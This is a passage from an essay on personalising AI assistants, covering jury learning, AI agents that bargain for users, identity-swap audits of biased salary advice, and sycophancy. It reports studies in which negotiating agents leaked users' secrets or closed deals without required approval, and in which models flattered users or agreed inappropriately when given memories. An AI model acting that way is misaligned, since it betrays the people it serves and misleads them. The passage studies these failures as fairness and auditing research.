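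Every model was accurate, and nobody changed their mind. Both operators can call their composition fair. The moderators' principles don't settle the matter either, because the post targets the managers but the housekeepers have less power. Even with a perfect model of each person, someone still has to decide whose verdicts count, and here that decision is a choice of standpoint.

Giving housekeepers seats also doesn't guarantee that a housekeepers' standpoint is represented, and Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that confusing the two can make developers falsely confident that they have included a group. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organizations. Timing also matters at the hotel, because models trained before the bus-stop conversation would predict the verdicts of women who each still blamed her back pain on her age.

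Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that jury learning has no equivalent of jurors talking to each other, that an operator could pick racist jurors, and that the method is unlikely to change who holds power. They also worry that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position and to escape blame. They propose publishing the jury's composition, letting people challenge it, and letting anyone try out other juries. If the hotel did this, it would still be choosing standpoints when it allocated jury seats, but staff could argue about the allocation. It would be evading that choice if it just told the housekeeper that a jury of her colleagues had removed her post.

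### Later juries

Some later work uses the word "jury" differently. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), the jury is a panel of language models that grade other models' output. Its members are chosen for their likely reliability on a given text, not to represent anyone. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) has language models play jurors with varied profiles in controversial criminal cases. Their verdicts depended partly on ideology and affinity, which fits research on human jurors. But the study stopped before jury discussion, so no juror had to answer another's argument.

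Ali and colleagues come closer to the original question, because they trained language models on different people's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, but training only on replies that all raters agreed on reduced it by just 0.039. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so requiring consensus discarded most of the data, which may account for much of the gap. Even so, a developer who recruits a panel carefully can still lose most of its ratings by requiring consensus.

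### Letting personal agents bargain

Defenders of per-user alignment could try to replace the operator who fills the seats with negotiation among AI agents, each aligned to what one person wants. Bargaining has an advantage over voting, because an agent can concede things its user hardly cares about in return for things she needs. Such trades could have helped the poorer students in the Pell Grant example.

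However, some people's agents may be better than others', and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of such differences. In December 2025, the company's Claude models interviewed 69 employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Each person's agent got $100 to spend and traded with the others without consulting that person again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and nobody knew who had which model.

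People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the advantage was around 13% each way. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, which could easily be chance. This isn't surprising, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65. Instructions to bargain harder made no significant difference, so a user who did suspect something couldn't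 have fixed it that way.

This was a pilot with colleagues who had volunteered, and only one of the four runs led to real exchanges, but other experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got better prices in simulated consumer markets, both as buyers and as sellers, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. That is bad for shoppers, because the seller is usually a company. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), 22.4% of the agreements between the weakest models left at least one side with a loss, compared with none of those between the strongest models.

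An agent can also betray its user while closing a deal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the user, such as keeping her secrets or getting her approval when she had asked for that. The rate ranged from 18% to 96% between models, which ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so better agents might be more faithful. Liu also measured the price of one indiscreet sentence. A simple rule-based agent normally secured 70% of the available gain. When it also revealed the worst terms its user would accept, it secured nothing, because the other side offered exactly those terms and held firm. (Liu made the other side deliberately ruthless, and today's models often fail to exploit such a slip.)

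### Equal agents and unequal bargains

Even if everyone has an equally skilled and perfectly faithful agent, the result still depends on what each side can fall back on if there is no deal. In the standard bargaining model, developed by the mathematician John Nash, the parties maximize the product of their gains over those fallbacks. If each extra room matters equally to both sides, they split the gains equally.

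The housekeeper would clean up to 22 rooms a day rather than lose her job, and the hotel would accept as few as 12 rather than lose her. (These numbers are also invented.) For a quota of q rooms, the product of the two sides' gains is (22 − q) × (q − 12), which is largest at 17. She cleans 16 now, so her agent, although excellent, has agreed to one more room a day.

| Situation | Most she would accept | Fewest the hotel would accept | Agreed quota |
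|---|---|---|---|
| She bargains alone | 22 | 12 | 17 |
| She has an offer from a hotel with a quota of 14 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| All eight housekeepers bargain together | 22 | 8 | 15 |

The agents' skill and loyalty are the same in every row. An outside offer helps the housekeeper because she can refuse anything worse, but no such offer exists if every hotel in the city has already raised its quota to 20. Bargaining together helps because the hotel can replace one housekeeper more easily than eight. Someone who looked only at the signed agreements would see mutual consent in each case, including the one that leaves her worse off than she is today.

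So bargaining still involves a choice of standpoint, made through the rules about who bargains as a unit, what is open to negotiation, and what happens if nobody agrees. If every person's agent negotiates separately, the housekeepers lose the advantage of acting together. On the staff forum, if a post stays up unless the agents agree to remove it, a person abused in the post has to offer the author something to take it down. The author has to make the offer if the rule is instead that the post comes down unless the agents agree to keep it.

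Even unanimous agreement can reflect prejudice. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, and they also earned less in deals all three accepted. Telling people that the AI was acting for a human didn't clearly reduce the gap. The game was artificial and all the players were recruited in the United States, but the results suggest that a housekeeper could lose something just by sending an agent to negotiate with people.

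Developers can try to screen out agreements that aren't genuine. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) has agents with opposed personas work out a joint answer, and tells the AI judge not to accept one if an agent gave in unwillingly. That catches openly grudging agreement. But the judge sees only the dialogue, so it could miss an unwilling concession if the housekeeper's agent, for example, politely accepted 17 rooms.

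*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents: giving everyone a basic service, and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. These would narrow the gap between Opus and Haiku, but not the gap between the housekeeper's fallback and the hotel's. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) predicts that widely available agents will help consumers by comparing prices and flagging deceptive ones. This seems plausible for shopping, because a buyer can usually walk away. The case for bargaining is much weaker when one side can't afford to walk away, as with a quota, or can't leave at all, as with a law.

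### Finding the disagreement before the vote

Individual models are more useful for preparing a shared decision than for making one. Suppose a school drafts a ban on phones and has a model of each of its 400 parents, based on earlier surveys. The models predict that 352 parents, or 88%, will support the ban. A single model of the average parent would show only this overall support, but the individual models also identify the 48 likely opponents. Nine of them turn out to have a child with diabetes who uses a phone to monitor blood sugar. The school can ask those nine parents what they need and add an exemption, which no method of counting votes on the original draft would have produced.

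Jury learning's interface similarly shows which jurors dissent and how they compare with the rest of their group. It could also warn the hotel that jury B's decision to remove the post depends on one seat. If a housekeeper took one of the managers' two seats, the average would fall from 1.08 to 0.79 and the post would stay. When a decision is that close, the forum should probably have a person read the post and hear from both sides.

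One reason to treat disagreement this way comes from Fazelpour and Fleisher, who argue that disagreement among well-informed people about a decision is evidence that everyone should be less confident in it. A system that reports only the result discards that evidence. They also think that much of the value of disagreement lies in the reasons people give when they have to justify themselves to someone who disagrees. Predicted ratings contain no reasons, so the school can use the models to find likely disagreements but not to learn the reasons behind them.

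The predictions can also mislead. The school may have no data on parents who never answer surveys, and staff may skip the meeting if they think they already know how it will go. Parents may change their minds once they hear about the blood-sugar monitors, and predictions from models trained on last year's answers won't reflect that. The school would do better to use the models to decide whom to invite and what to ask, and leave the vote to the parents.

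## Checking whether personalization hides inequality between users

Everyone can see the result when a forum removes a post, but an assistant's advice is private. If an assistant tells two equally qualified people to ask for different salaries, each sees only one figure and has no reason to suspect that there is another. A developer who wants to know whether personalization treats people unequally therefore has to look for such differences.

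### Swapping one fact about the user

The basic method is an identity-swap audit:

1. The auditor writes a request, such as "What salary should I ask for?"
2. She builds two user models that differ only in one social characteristic, such as gender. She can state it outright or imply it with a first name.
3. She sends the request many times under each user model.
4. She compares the answers, for example by averaging the recommended salaries.

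Many fairness tests cover systems that judge somebody else, such as a program that ranks job applicants. In 2024, OpenAI studied how ChatGPT treats the person asking, which it called first-person fairness. It swapped users' names for ones that suggested a different gender or ethnic background and compared the answers. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) had models suggest an opening figure for a salary negotiation to different kinds of user. It set every request in Denver in 2024, because pay in a place like the San Francisco Bay Area is unusual enough to distort the results.

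The repetition in step 3 is necessary because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the recommended salary varies between runs with a standard deviation of €6,000. With ten runs per user model, the margin of error on the difference between two average salaries is about €5,300, so a real gap of €3,000 could easily be mistaken for chance variation. With 400 runs each, the margin falls to about €830.

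A good audit also includes a fact about the user that shouldn't affect the answers. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave some AI agents a memory that their user keeps a houseplant on their desk. If this memory had changed the answers as much as a memory of the user's politics did, the cause would have been having a memory at all, not what it contained. On average, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect.

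### Profiles and other people's feelings

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether a stored user profile changes how well models understand emotions. They took 30 descriptions of people and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. In the advantaged version, for example, one historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university. In the disadvantaged version, she teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans.

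Fifteen models then took a standard test of emotional understanding, with or without one of these profiles in memory. The questions are about people other than the user. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to pick what he most likely feels (joy). The researchers removed nine of the 42 questions because annotators judged that people from different backgrounds might reasonably answer them differently. The right answers to the other 33 don't depend on who is asking, so a profile that changes a model's score on them is causing or preventing mistakes.

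The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91 | 80.10 | 77.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85 | 81.62 | 76.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.55 | 75.96 | 70.81 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64 | 69.92 | 69.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.64 | 58.69 | 65.56 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, and Qwen2.5 7B did significantly better for disadvantaged ones. The other eight showed no significant gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap between the two kinds of user was under 3 points, but adding any profile lowered its score by more than 10. An auditor who compared only the two profiles would have missed this larger drop, which was caused by irrelevant facts about the user.

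The researchers also had some of the models recommend how to handle a difficult situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse recommendations than men, while a small Qwen model gave women and non-binary people better ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Since the direction of the bias varied between models, a developer can't assume that another company's audit applies to its own model.

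### Salary advice by first name

Bad salary advice might cost users money. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran two identity-swap audits of advice on negotiating a job offer. In the first, 6,000 requests stated the candidate's gender outright, and the average recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men. In the second, 80,000 requests to four models implied gender through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended more for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.

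The models also gave men and women different advice about what else to negotiate for. When they ranked 25 terms of employment, they put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. In the open-ended advice of the first study, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in answers to women. Yet the requests did not mention anyone's children, partner or wishes.

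Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The differences between the answers were systematic. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (an absolute correlation of 0.71).

The study used simulated candidates and names that Americans associate with White people, and nobody used the advice in a real negotiation. The average gap across the four models, $5,820, depends heavily on one of them, so the gap's consistent direction is better evidence than its size.

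### Equal satisfaction and unequal advice

A company might expect its satisfaction scores to reveal a problem like this. Suppose 500 women and 500 men ask a career assistant what salary to request for the same job, a supervisor's post at a hotel that would pay up to €40,000. They then rate the advice from 1 to 5. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary they expected | €34,000 | €37,000 |
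| Average salary the assistant recommended | €35,000 | €38,000 |
| Average satisfaction | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The satisfaction scores are equal even when the company splits them by gender. An identity-swap audit, which sends the same request under a woman's name and a man's name, finds the €3,000 difference.

The scores don't show this inequality because users can compare the advice only with what they expected. Everyone heard a figure €1,000 above their expectation, so everyone was equally pleased. The women had expected less, perhaps because employers had paid them less before, so they heard lower figures but gave the same scores.

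Training the assistant on these ratings could even preserve the gap. Suppose users most like a figure €1,000 above their expectation, and take off 0.2 points for every €1,000 above or below that figure, because higher figures look unrealistic and lower ones are disappointing. If the company raised its recommendation for women to €38,000, their average rating would drop from 4.3 to 3.7. Training on the ratings would therefore move the recommendation back towards €35,000. If everyone gets the salary they ask for, plus a rise of 3% a year, each woman will have earned about €34,400 less than each man after ten years.

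### What the user said and what the system inferred

Unequal answers can be fair. If a woman tells her assistant that she wants to work from home, it should advise her on how to negotiate for that. This is *accommodation*, where the answer differs because of something the user said, rather than *stereotyping*, where it differs because of something the system inferred from the user's identity.

An auditor can separate the two by varying what users say as well as who they are. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how often an assistant recommends flexible hours as one of the three most important things to negotiate.

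| What the user said | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like flexible hours" | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing about hours or pay | 60% | 30% |
| "Pay matters most to me" | 35% | 10% |

The first row shows accommodation, since men and women who ask for the same thing get the same advice. The second shows stereotyping. The third is worse, because the assistant keeps recommending flexible hours to many women who have told it they care more about something else.

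Hagar's experiment included a similar comparison. In 3,000 trials, six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. Every trial of a question used the same ten search results, and most trials included a one-sentence memory about the user. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, the models accommodated the user by citing that publisher among their first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. When the memory gave only an occupation that tends to go with a party, such as college professor or real estate broker, the political balance of the sources didn't change significantly, so the models didn't noticeably stereotype users by job.

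"The user identifies as a Republican" is harder to classify because it states the user's party but not what she wants to read. She might be asking because she already knows her own side's view. The statement shifted the sources to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers, though the shift was clear in only two of the six models individually.

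Accommodation can also go wrong. Another memory said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With that memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without any memory. OpenAI's three models never cited one. (Citing an article doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it.)

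*ConMem* (2026) automates part of this judgement. An AI auditor compares an answer written with a particular memory to one written without it. The auditor classes a change as useful only if the change is relevant, appropriately limited and supported by the earlier conversation. It classes unsupported or overgeneralized changes as a risk. Because the auditor examines one case at a time, a developer would still have to check whether the risky changes affect some groups more than others.

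In real products, it is harder to tell what the user said from what the system inferred. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested under European data protection law and donated. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the 2,050 memories without a detectable request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories came directly from what users had told ChatGPT, which leaves 16% for an auditor to examine. About half of all the memories contained psychological information, such as that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. An assistant with that memory might suggest a cautious salary without the user knowing why.

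Neither study compared the answers that different groups received. So the evidence from a deployed product is about what the product stores, and the evidence of unequal answers comes from tests that researchers set up.

### What if the stereotype is accurate?

Women may on average care more than men about flexible hours. If so, an assistant that guesses this preference from a user's gender will please more users than one that doesn't, and a defender could say it is only making a good prediction.

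Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about her preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite evidence that the difference between men's and women's preferences shrinks when people are reminded how much family-friendly terms cost them in pay over time. An assistant that steers women towards those terms may help maintain the preferences it is meant to predict. Zhong and colleagues found that predictions of survey answers are also pulled towards group averages, but those predictions don't influence what anyone asks an employer for.

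The objection has some force for flexible hours, since an assistant has to list something first, though it could also ask, "Do you care more about pay or about your hours?" The objection fails for salary. Few people would prefer less money for the same job on the same terms, so the lower figure doesn't reflect a difference in taste.

An identity swap also reveals only differences between the identities the auditor thinks to swap. At the hotel, the assistant might give male and female housekeepers the same tips on pacing themselves, and so pass an audit by gender. To find unequal treatment by occupation, the auditor could ask whether 16 rooms a day is a reasonable quota, first as a housekeeper and then as the manager. The practical suggestions should differ, because the housekeeper cleans the rooms and the manager writes the roster, but the information about injuries should be the same. An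 auditor whose list of identities includes gender and ethnicity but not occupation has chosen a standpoint. If the company publishes the list, the housekeepers can at least object to it.

### When users have nothing to compare

Audits are the work of specialists, but the housekeepers found their problem by talking at a bus stop. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that personalization can prevent this kind of discovery. Their argument has four premises:

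1. Profiling isolates people, because each person gets different content and can't see what others get. They call this condition epistemic fragmentation.
2. Isolated people can't compare their experiences, so they don't notice patterns that they share.
3. People need such comparisons to develop the concepts that name a shared wrong, and to learn to apply them.
4. Groups that already suffer injustice are the ones that algorithms most often harm, so they lose the most.

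They conclude that profiling can cause *hermeneutical injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for what happens when a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly prevents people from understanding their own experience. Her best-known case is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before there was a name for it. Wood understood what had happened to her only after she spoke to Lin Farley at Cornell University, whose students had been comparing similar experiences. Farley and her students coined the term "sexual harassment".

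Milano and Prunkl distinguish three ways in which this process can fail. People may never form the concept, the people who make decisions may not take it up, or someone may not realize that a widely known concept applies to her. For example, a woman may know what sex discrimination is and still assume that she sees only low-paid job adverts because of her qualifications. In 2015, researchers found that Google showed fewer adverts for high-paying jobs to users whose advertising settings were set to female. The women affected could not have discovered this themselves, because they had no way to see the adverts that men got.

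The argument is about feeds, search results, adverts and online shops, so its premises need separate checking for assistants.

The first half of premise 1 carries over, perhaps more strongly. Two people may still come across the same recommended video, but an assistant writes each answer for one conversation. However, users can show their answers to each other, and a suspicious user can run a small identity swap by asking the same question under another name. Private answers also don't necessarily isolate people. The housekeepers share a bus stop whatever their assistants tell them, and would become isolated only if they took their problems to the assistant instead of to each other. That is plausible for embarrassing problems, but none of the studies described here measured it.

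Premise 2 has some indirect support from Anthropic's experiment, in which people mostly didn't notice when they had the weaker bargaining agent. This shows that unequal treatment is hard to notice without a comparison, but it doesn't show that assistants make people compare less often.

Premise 3 is weaker for assistants than for adverts. An assistant can explain sex discrimination to a user, which an advert for a low-paid job can't do, and it could have told the young Toole about colorism. An assistant is less helpful when nobody has formed the concept yet. Wood's case is good evidence that people can form a new concept by comparing experiences, but one case can't show that people who use personal assistants will form fewer new concepts.

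Premise 4 is plausible but largely untested for assistants. Fang and colleagues found that disadvantaged users often got worse answers, though not from every model. This does not establish whether those users would also find it harder than others to discover the disparity. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that fragmentation can be welcome, because privacy lets people explore ideas without fear, and that the internet has helped members of marginalized groups find each other.

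The risk is real and the mechanism is plausible, but a developer shouldn't cite the argument as evidence that personal assistants already have this effect.

### Agreeing with everyone

An assistant can also keep people from noticing a shared problem by confirming what each of them already believes. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly as agreement when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

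Suppose a housekeeper says she can't finish her rooms because she has become slow, and her manager says his staff can't finish because they are slow. Two sycophantic assistants would each agree with their own user. The housekeeper would get sympathy and the manager a tighter roster, but both would be told that the housekeeper is the problem. Sycophancy reinforces what people already think, including the low opinion some have of themselves, so it doesn't automatically favour whoever is complaining.

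The best-known case, a flattering update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, affected everyone at once. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and withdrew it the following week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It promised better training and testing, as well as more personalization, saying that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week.

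Later studies suggest that personalization may make sycophancy worse. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks. They then tested how models answered requests for personal advice with and without information from those conversations. An AI judge checked whether the answers ever suggested that the user was in the wrong. Adding a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

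Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to invite agreement. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. A conversation with a *different* invented user also raised it, though long analytical text slightly reduced it. So part of the effect seems to come from personal conversation in general, not from a match with the user's own views.

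They also checked whether people prefer flattery. In three large collections of human comparisons, the preferred answer was only slightly more agreeable than the other one, and often in cases where agreement was right. This makes annotators' taste for flattery a less convincing general explanation, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation, since thumbs-up ratings in a live product may work differently from annotators' choices.

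Models can also drift towards the user during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read fixed statements about controversial topics or debate the topics with a chatbot. The people hardly changed their minds, but the chatbots moved substantially towards the users' positions. When the chatbot had personal information about the user, both changed their positions more.

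The evidence indicates that adding memory can make a model more sycophantic. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can avoid this effect, at least on that test.

### Would anyone have noticed a personal version?

Users may have caught the GPT-4o problem quickly because they all received the same update. They could compare examples and see that the change had affected everyone in the same week. OpenAI thanked the people who spoke up.

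Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 complains publicly about a flaw. If the flaw affects 500 million users, 50,000 people complain, and most of them mention the same week. If it develops gradually and appears only with a type of user model that 50,000 people have, five people complain over several months, and each seems to have just had an odd conversation.

But the case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the flattery was also blatant, which would have made it easier to notice in any system. A shared model can have a milder flaw for a long time without users doing much about it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier research that found sycophancy toward users in general in five different assistants. Sharing the same update probably helped people recognize a sudden and obvious change, but it doesn't seem to be enough for a subtle one.

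Defenders of per-user alignment can add that uniform systems hide inequality too. Milano and Prunkl discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to estimate how much care patients needed. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past care. Black patients had received less care than equally ill White patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. The same formula applied to everybody, but the patients didn't know an algorithm was assessing them. Scientists discovered the problem in a large hospital's records.

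This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that giving everyone the same model would make inequality visible. To see inequality, people need to be able to compare results, and a uniform rule doesn't guarantee that they can. Personalization still adds a difficulty, because it can create new differences. Without profiles, the models that Fang and colleagues tested had no information to distinguish advantaged users from disadvantaged ones.

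Published rules can help outsiders make the comparison. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT wouldn't proactively remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. Dash and colleagues could test this rule by pooling participants' private histories. They found data in the law's most sensitive categories, most often about health, in 7% of the memories, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. These figures are approximate, since an AI model did the sorting and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. If a company publishes no rule about salary advice, outsiders can still find a gap, but they can't show that the company broke a promise.

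### Letting people compare again

An assistant could also do some of the comparing itself. If a company found the link between quotas and sore backs in its users' conversations, it could have the assistant tell the housekeeper, "Cleaners with more than 15 rooms a day mention back pain about twice as often as those with fewer." A uniform system without memory would have trouble doing this, so personalization might help people discover a shared problem sooner than they would by talking at a bus stop.

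The company would have to be careful, because people who mention pain to an assistant aren't a random sample, and at a hotel with eight housekeepers, the manager could easily guess who had complained. Pooling reports from many hotels would help protect privacy and improve the comparison. The company might not want to make the comparison, though, because if the hotel is paying for the assistant, its manager may prefer a version that doesn't mention other people's back pain.

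Milano and Prunkl suggest searchable collections of what platforms show to different audiences, new ways for users to compare experiences, and better data access for researchers. An assistant's conversations are too private to publish, so developers would have to adapt these ideas.

| Remedy | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Showing users the answers that other kinds of user get | Different answers to the same question | Bad advice that everybody gets |
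| Pooled complaint records | Problems that many people report, even if they all got the same answer | Harm that people blame on themselves |
| Group-level identity-swap audits | Differences linked to the characteristics on the auditor's list | Characteristics that nobody listed, and what users do with the advice |
| Donated user histories | What a real product stores about people | Whether the stored information changes the answers |

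For the first remedy, a company could publish answers to a few hundred standard questions for a range of invented user models. It could also add a button that answers a user's question again without using her profile. Either would let the woman who heard €35,000 find out that others hear €38,000. A button helps only people who think to press it, so the assistant could offer the second answer unprompted when the topic is pay, health or a legal dispute.

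Complaint records would be the best of the four for the room quota, because the housekeepers' problem doesn't depend on any difference between their answers. But if the form offers only "rude", "inaccurate" and "unsafe", a housekeeper who has a sore back but received a polite, accurate answer has no suitable category to choose. A free-text box would help, as would letting a union or another group file one complaint on behalf of many people.

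Identity-swap audits are the easiest for a company to run before it releases a system, and it should repeat them after every attempt to fix the system. Fang and colleagues trained two small models to ignore irrelevant facts about the user. In one, the gap in favour of advantaged users shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 0.4. In the other, a 5.5-point gap in their favour became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged users. Both models also got slightly worse at following instructions.
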